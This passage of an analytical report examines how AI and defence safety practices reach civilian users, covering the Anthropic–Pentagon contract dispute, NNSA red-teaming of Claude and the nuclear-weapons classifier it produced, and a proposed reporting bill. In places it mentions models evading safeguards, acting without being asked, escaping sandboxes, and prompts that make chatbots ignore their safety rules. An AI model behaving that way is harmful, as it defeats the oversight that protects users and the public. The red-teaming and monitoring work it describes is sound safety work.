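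Civilian offices were also due to receive the military version. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. If those offices received it with the same limited monitoring, civilian officials would have had fewer automatic safeguards than ordinary customers have.

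Before the Pentagon approved a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud companies ran security tests and evaluated the model independently. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic did not run or supervise this work, but it responded to the Pentagon's feedback.

That feedback could help civilians. If testers found that Claude Gov misread tables of figures, Anthropic might find the same fault in the commercial model and correct it in both. The company also underwent 18 months of vetting for clearance to support top secret projects, and some of the resulting security measures might protect its other work. The court's findings include no example of either benefit, and outsiders would have difficulty finding one.

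### Two limits the Pentagon refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei had different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A supplier ought to share this kind of knowledge, as a manufacturer does when it warns that an aircraft is unsafe above a certain speed. His case for limiting surveillance was also partly technical, since he thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, which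 is as much a political judgement as an engineering one.

The government argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also said that one proposal would have required the Pentagon to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is what Anthropic proposed, a commander would have good reason to object. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can decline military business but can't expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

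Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model after delivery. The court found it undisputed that the company could not view, change or shut down Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and noted that the government had largely abandoned that part of its case. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws that let it exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems.

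### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and the judge found that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She noted that Hegseth had also threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which was hard to reconcile with thinking the company was a saboteur. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

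On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law. It found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three earlier cases. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

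The different laws explain only some of the disagreement, since one court found constitutional violations and the other found none. The rulings are about speech, procedure and the government's power over its suppliers. Neither depended on whether Claude can safely select targets, so they are poor evidence about which of the two limits was justified on safety grounds.

In this dispute, Anthropic tried to transfer a practice from the company into defence, and the Pentagon rejected its version. Yet OpenAI's agreement includes red lines on the same two subjects, along with the "all lawful purposes" wording. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to letting a supplier decide when they applied.

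The dispute could still affect civilian users. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Hegseth's order would have cost it civilian business with every company that also sells to the military. The California court ruled that this boycott exceeded his authority, but other AI companies might still hesitate to announce limits of their own for any customer, military or civilian. There is no sign that Anthropic weakened the safeguards on its commercial model because of the dispute.

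### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

The best example of a safeguard that reached civilian users began before any of these contracts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after America's nuclear weapons and is part of the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. In April 2024, its experts began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to help develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model.

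A private company struggles to test for this danger on its own. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so its staff may not recognise a dangerous answer. The NNSA could recognise one but couldn't simply tell people without clearances why it was dangerous. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so it couldn't hand them over for checking.

After a year of red teaming, the two organisations found a way round both problems. Anthropic describes the steps:

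- The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it.
- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which works rather like an email spam filter.
- Anthropic generated artificial conversations, some worrying and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA. This avoided the use of real ones.
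- The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier before repeating the test.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

### What 96% accuracy means

These figures say more about the test than they first appear to. All the mistakes were weapons questions that the classifier missed. If h is the share of test conversations that were about weapons, then

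5.2% × h = 3.8%,

which makes h about 73%. Nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were dangerous, whereas very few real ones are. The overall accuracy would therefore be quite different in real use, and the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags by mistake matters far more.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 artificial prompts. If it used 300, about 81 were harmless. By the rule used earlier for safety cases, 81 trials without an error give an upper limit of 3 ÷ 81, or 3.7%, on the false-alarm rate, with 95% confidence. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that false alarms are rare.

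Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 20 dangerous ones. The classifier would catch about 19 of the dangerous ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, there would be 100 false alarms, and only about 16% of the flagged conversations would be dangerous. If it wrongly flagged 3.7% of them, the upper limit, there would be 3,700 false alarms.

The classifier raised false alarms after Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. Anthropic then applied a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that they were harmless. This two-stage design makes sense for a rare danger, because the first stage can be sensitive as long as the second removes most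 of the false alarms.

The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. That is a fair test of whether it works in real use, although a real weapons designer would probably try harder to disguise the question. Anthropic calls the classifier an "experimental addition" to its safeguards and has published no error rates for real conversations. All the performance figures come from Anthropic, though the NNSA checked the labels in the artificial tests.

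This is at least a partial transfer by the test used so far. The route is well documented, and knowledge from a weapons agency now affects how a company monitors a civilian product. But the NNSA contributed expertise, not an established practice that had done the same job in defence, and no contract required the classifier. The classifier became public in August 2025, a month after the Pentagon's $200 million award, but this timing does not show that the award led to it. By August the partnership was more than a year old, and the classifier was already monitoring some of Claude's traffic.

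Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other AI developers could build something similar with the NNSA. Those developers don't have to do so, and it is unclear whether any have. The partnership was also vulnerable to the dispute with the Pentagon. After the president's order, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. The court's account of those orders doesn't mention the classifier. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, but updating it would be harder without the agency's help.

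### Testing firms

A company that tests AI for the Pentagon could use the same methods for civilian customers. The best-documented example is still Edge Case Research. Its robot-testing tool reached civilian customers, but no one is known to have gained the power to stop a release as a result.

Equally clear examples are hard to find among firms that test language models. Some firms sell to both military and civilian customers, but that alone doesn't show which they had first or whether their civilian tests came from military work. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a tester might learn from a classified project which questions expose a model's weaknesses but be unable to use them for a bank or a hospital. The NNSA solved a similar problem by writing a list that Anthropic could see, but this took deliberate effort by an agency with a reason to help.

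### Reports every 90 days

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a more direct link between contracts and company behaviour. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

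Vincent describes three main duties:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the information already given to the Pentagon is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model | Within seven days of discovering that the problem is material |

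The information would include a company's security measures, who has access to its models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks focuses more on spies and stolen technology.

These duties could affect civilian users because companies often sell civilians the same models they sell the military, or closely related ones. If a civilian user finds a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, and the Pentagon uses the same model, the company might have to report the weakness. It would therefore need staff and software to spot such problems in civilian conversations, where many of them will first appear. It would then have little reason to fix only the military version. A company might also protect all its weights to the standard the Pentagon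 expects, since anyone who stole a shared model's weights would have both the civilian and the military product.

Several things could limit the benefit to civilian users. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so civilian customers and regulators might never see them. Reporting a fault doesn't fix it, and none of these three duties would stop a company from releasing a model. The seven-day deadline starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material. If its staff take 30 days to decide, the Pentagon could wait 37 days. A company could also build a separate model for the military and argue that faults in its civilian products are irrelevant.

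The $100 million threshold might exclude some important developers. Much depends on whether it applies to a contract's ceiling or to what the Pentagon spends. All four of the 2025 awards would qualify based on their ceilings, but perhaps none would based on spending. Anthropic might be exempt from the duties altogether because the Pentagon has cancelled its contracts, although millions of civilians could go on using Claude.

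The Senate bill, which would create obligations, was still only a proposal in early December 2026 and does not appear to have advanced since October. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), a weaker measure offered to the House in June, would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting spies. It states that no company would have to follow the advice.

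### NIST's civilian evaluations

Civilian testing of AI doesn't have to depend on defence contracts. NIST, the standards institute behind the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, is part of the Department of Commerce. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers can't see the data beforehand, they can't train a model to do well on those particular questions, as they often can with public tests.

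NIST's work makes it harder to credit defence contracts with improvements in civilian AI, because a company that sells to the Pentagon and also takes part in a NIST evaluation might fix the same fault for either reason. Private cooperation with the White House adds to the difficulty, since outsiders will struggle to trace the source of a safeguard that nobody announces. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration and AI companies were developing safety measures in secret, while members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

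Some senators want civilian rules that don't rely on military purchasing, which could cover companies that have never sold anything to the Pentagon. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that in October, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory. Their letter also asked agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for models that escape a sandbox, the closed environment where developers test them.

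## Why do some safety practices transfer and others stay in defence?

Safety practices seem to transfer most easily when someone in civilian industry already has a reason to want them and experienced people bring them over. Secrecy, liability and cost explain some of the failures, but none explains them all. Differences in who may accept a risk matter less than one might expect, because engineers can use a defence method for estimating risk without adopting defence decisions about which risks to accept. The US Navy's influence on civilian nuclear power is the best example of people bringing practices with them, although much of the evidence comes from an insider.

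### Who may accept a risk

In the Army's truck project, an official accepts the remaining risk, while civilian standards refer to society's values. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) quotes international guidance that defines a tolerable risk as one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262, the car standard, refers to "valid societal moral concepts".

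Society's values aren't set out as engineering limits, so civilian engineers have to translate them, and those limits may be unclear or incomplete. A military supplier has a more definite target because it needs to satisfy the buyer. But the people exposed to the danger may not be the ones who decide how much risk is acceptable.

Braun and colleagues, who bring a background in car safety to defence, divide a weapon's risks into three categories. Their example is a missile system that protects a populated area from air attack.

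| Category | Example | How to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm | Debris falls on a house, or a missile launches without a command | Reduce it, as in civilian engineering |
| Intended harm | A missile destroys an attacking aircraft | Military decisions and the laws of war |
| Harm from an outside threat | An undefended aircraft reaches its target | Compare deploying the system with not deploying it |

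The last category can change the answer completely. Suppose an undefended attack kills four people on average. The missiles prevent three of those deaths, but their debris kills an average of 0.5 people per attack, so they save 2.5 lives. Accidents with the missiles kill another 0.05 people a year, whether or not anyone attacks. If there are *a* attacks a year, the number of lives saved each year is

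2.5*a* − 0.05.

The missiles save lives overall if there is more than one attack every 50 years. In a country that nobody attacks, they only cause accidents. Nobody knows the attack rate in advance, and the missiles may change it by deterring an enemy or becoming a target. Braun and colleagues add that developing a weapon can take decades, so it may be used in a very different security situation from the one it was designed for.

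A parcel company has no enemy to include in this calculation, but robotaxi companies make a similar argument when they say their cars will prevent more crashes than they cause. Military and civilian reasoning about risk are therefore closer than the official definitions suggest. Koopman and Widen object to relying on the robotaxi companies' argument alone, partly because it is hard to find a fair comparison with human drivers. A good average can also hide unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions.

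The history supports the idea that methods for analysing risk transfer more readily than rules for accepting it. Fault trees transferred well, and they give the same probability whether a general or a nuclear regulator uses them. There is much less evidence that civilians adopted the matrix in MIL-STD-882, which the Pentagon uses to decide how senior an official must be to accept each risk. In the other direction, Australia's armed forces adopted DO-178C from civil aviation but still make their own decisions about military risk.

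### Secrets

A civilian company that finds a weakness in a product can often warn its customers and competitors, but an army may have good reason not to. If testers found that a pattern on a crate made the truck's cameras miss people, publishing the pattern would help other developers fix their networks but would also help an enemy attack the truck. Braun and colleagues want the armed forces to discuss risks honestly with the public, but accept that full disclosure could increase the threat.

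The costs of secrecy are best documented for inventions. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then cancelled the orders in bulk when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found that companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960, and that some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. The orders also kept inventions off the market for a time, and Gross found that later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for long periods.

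These results show that lifting secrecy doesn't immediately undo its effects. They are only indirect evidence about safety, since a company may have less to gain from copying a hazard analysis than from copying a patentable machine.

Secrecy also can't explain most of the failures in this history. The Pentagon published the Orange Book and its system safety standard, and DARPA released its tools for testing attacks on machine learning. Anyone could use them, but there is little evidence that civilian companies relied on the safety standard or DARPA's tools to decide whether a product was safe. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for test results than for general methods. For example, government experts had to write a less secret list of warning signs before Anthropic could build its nuclear weapons classifier.

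Export controls could have a similar effect, since American rules cover both weapons and technical information about them. A company with foreign staff might decide that sharing a test method between its military and civilian teams was not worth the legal risk. This explanation is plausible, but it lacks a well-documented case involving a safety practice.

### The helicopter hatch

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and other equipment blocked its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

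The case led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). By five votes to four, the judges ruled that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a defective design if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment matched them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

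The majority reasoned that choosing a military design can involve trading some safety for combat effectiveness, and did not want juries to second-guess that choice. They also expected contractors to pass the cost of damages on to the government through higher prices. They did not decide whether the manufacturer met the conditions, but sent the case back for the lower court to clarify whether it had taken over the jury's role.

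William Brennan, one of the dissenting judges, pointed out that Boyle's family could have sued if the company had designed the same hatch for a commercial customer. He feared that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp". He also argued that liability gives companies a reason to prevent an accident when prevention costs less than the expected harm.

If each truck has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone during its life, and a court would award $5 million for the death, the maker's expected liability is $500 per truck. It would therefore save money by fitting a $300 sensor that prevents the accident. But if the Army has approved a design without the sensor, and the maker meets all three conditions, its expected liability falls to zero. Its only financial reasons to suggest the sensor are then its reputation and the hope of future orders.

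The maker can't use the defence when it sells trucks to the parcel company, so it has a strong reason to bring over any safety practice that works. But it may have fewer such practices to bring, because the defence gave it less reason to develop them for the Army. As Brennan noticed, this argument is weaker if contractors pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government, because the threat of being sued may then never have influenced them much.

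Liability also gives companies less reason to keep hazard records in civilian work than in defence. A defence contractor can use its records to prove that it warned the government. In a civilian lawsuit, the same records could help an injured person prove that the maker knew about the danger. Martelaro and colleagues cited this fear as a reason some organisations avoid looking for hazards. A company might therefore keep careful records for the Army but not for its civilian business, although there is no good measurement of how often this happens.

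The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the limits of the defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative employed through the contractor Fluor set off a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him poorly. The Court voted six to three to reject the lower court's reason for blocking an injured soldier's lawsuit. It said the 1988 ruling protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue. That protection generally doesn't cover a stock product or a feature that the government's specifications don't mention.

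The ruling does not concern AI, but a company that sells the Pentagon its standard model probably resembles the seller of a stock helicopter. The contractor defence would then give it little protection, and it would have less reason to maintain different safety practices for military and civilian customers. The defence might give more protection to a company that built a model to detailed military specifications.

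### Cost, operators and the single customer

Armed forces can pay for safety work that civilian customers would not, such as the MoD's extra analysis of the C-130J's software. Cost is also a more likely reason than secrecy that the F-16's ground collision avoidance system has not spread to small aeroplanes, since NASA had already adapted the design for them.

A single powerful customer can also impose the same practice on a chain of suppliers, as the Air Force did when it required fault trees from seven Minuteman contractors. Civilian customers are more scattered, and each may choose a cheaper supplier. But a contract covers only what the customer buys, so few manufacturers aimed for the Orange Book's strictest grades.

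A safety practice is more likely to last if the supplier finds it useful for other work, as Lockheed did with the SPARK programming language. The military customer paid for the difficult first attempt, and Lockheed could then decide whether to continue.

Some practices depend on control over the people who operate the equipment. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, submitted testimony about his methods in May 1979, two months after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. According to an outline by the Naval Reactors Historical Association, 84 of the testimony's 112 pages described the training of reactor operators. The navy could choose those operators, train them for as long as it wanted and remove the ones who performed badly. A nuclear power company can do much of this too, but a company that offers a chatbot to anyone with an account can't.

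### Do military technologies spill over?

Economists have studied the related question of whether military research benefits the rest of the economy. Radar and jet engines encouraged the idea that useful military technology "spins off" into civilian products. John Alic and colleagues argued in *Beyond Spinoff* (1992) that this process was neither automatic nor free. ITIF, a Washington think tank, describes a view, more common since the 1990s, that much defence technology is now too specialised to have civilian uses.

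Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tested how government research spending affects business productivity across the American economy. Business productivity is the amount that companies produce from a given quantity of labour and capital. They picked out major changes in the budgets that Congress approved for five agencies after the Second World War, choosing changes that were unlikely to be a response to economic conditions. They then tracked productivity using quarterly data from 1948 to 2021.

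Fieldhouse and Mertens found that an increase in non-defence research that raised the government's total stock of research by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%, with the clearest effect after eight to 15 years. For defence research, they found little evidence of a lasting increase within 15 years. They suggest that secrecy may limit the benefits, and that defence money goes mostly to developing and improving products rather than basic research. The benefits might also take longer to appear. Their estimates for defence vary so much that the result is inconclusive.

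Other studies are more favourable. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) compared industries across the mostly rich OECD countries and also used data on French companies. Governments may give more research money to industries that are already doing well, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To reduce this problem, the researchers used predicted changes in defence research spending. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens's summary, defence research increased both private research and productivity growth. ITIF also cites Mirko Draca's study of American military purchases between 1966 and 2003, which found that military sales encouraged innovation more than civilian sales did.

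These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because defence spending could help the industries that receive it without producing a gain large enough to detect in the American economy as a whole.

None of the studies measures safety practices. A company can copy a better engine and sell it, but copying a hazard analysis usually means paying for work whose only return is avoiding an accident. Productivity figures might even fall while engineers do the extra work. Patents are a poor guide too, since Boeing's engineers could carry fault trees from missiles to airliners without patenting anything. A study could therefore find large benefits from military research, or none, regardless of whether safety practices spread.

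### The nuclear navy and INPO

After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants and raise standards. It inspected 104 reactors every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO is separate from the NRC, the government regulator.

INPO's first chief executive was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral from Rickover's programme. His successor, Zack Pate, had commanded nuclear submarines and worked directly for Rickover. In a letter about the navy's influence, Pate (2015) reports that 65 veterans of the programme worked at INPO in about 1990. They made up roughly one in six of its staff, but nine of its top 11 executives. More than 20 of the 65 had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser.

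The influence extended well beyond INPO. Pate met navy veterans at every American nuclear plant he visited, and at some they made up more than half of the control room operators. Two retired admirals from the programme, Lando Zech and Kenneth Carr, chaired the NRC in succession from 1986 to 1991. In 1983 the chairman of the company that owned Three Mile Island asked Rickover to assess whether its nuclear subsidiary was fit to run the undamaged reactor there. The Naval Reactors Historical Association quotes his conclusion that the subsidiary had the necessary "management competence and integrity".

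Rickover doubted that anyone could copy one part of his programme without the rest. In his testimony, which the NRC holds, he said that each element depended on all the others and complained that people expected a "simple, easy gimmick". If he was right, a power company that copied the navy's checklists would gain little without its training and discipline. Hiring hundreds of people who had worked under the whole system was a better way to transfer both. Fault trees can be copied on their own, because an engineer can learn the calculation on a course and use it in another organisation.

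Pate argues that the veterans brought high standards, personal accountability and a habit of putting safety first. He credits them with a major part in turning the American nuclear industry from one of the worst performers in the world into one of the best. He ran INPO for much of that time and admired Rickover, so he is not a neutral judge. He acknowledges that many people without a navy background also contributed. The accident had also given every company a reason to improve. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, emphasises the industry's success in regulating itself.

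People clearly moved, but it is harder to show which naval practices came with them, because Pate describes attitudes more than procedures. The transfer also did not happen through a defence contract, since most of them had operated the navy's own reactors.

Personal ties had practical advantages. In 1989, a few weeks before INPO and its foreign partners were due to launch a world association of nuclear operators in Moscow, a senior official at the Department of Energy ordered INPO to stop. Pate telephoned the energy secretary, James Watkins, at home that Saturday. Watkins, a retired admiral, had once held the same post under Rickover as Pate. On Monday he signed a letter withdrawing the order. Pate considers this a benefit of the navy's legacy, and the association may well have improved safety. But the same ties could make it harder for a regulator to confront a former colleague who was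 running a plant badly.

Other industries may struggle to repeat this. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission asked whether oil and gas companies could improve their safety culture as the nuclear industry had. They could set up a similar institute, but they had no workforce that a navy had spent decades training. AI companies are in much the same position, because most people who have built and run large language models already work in civilian industry.
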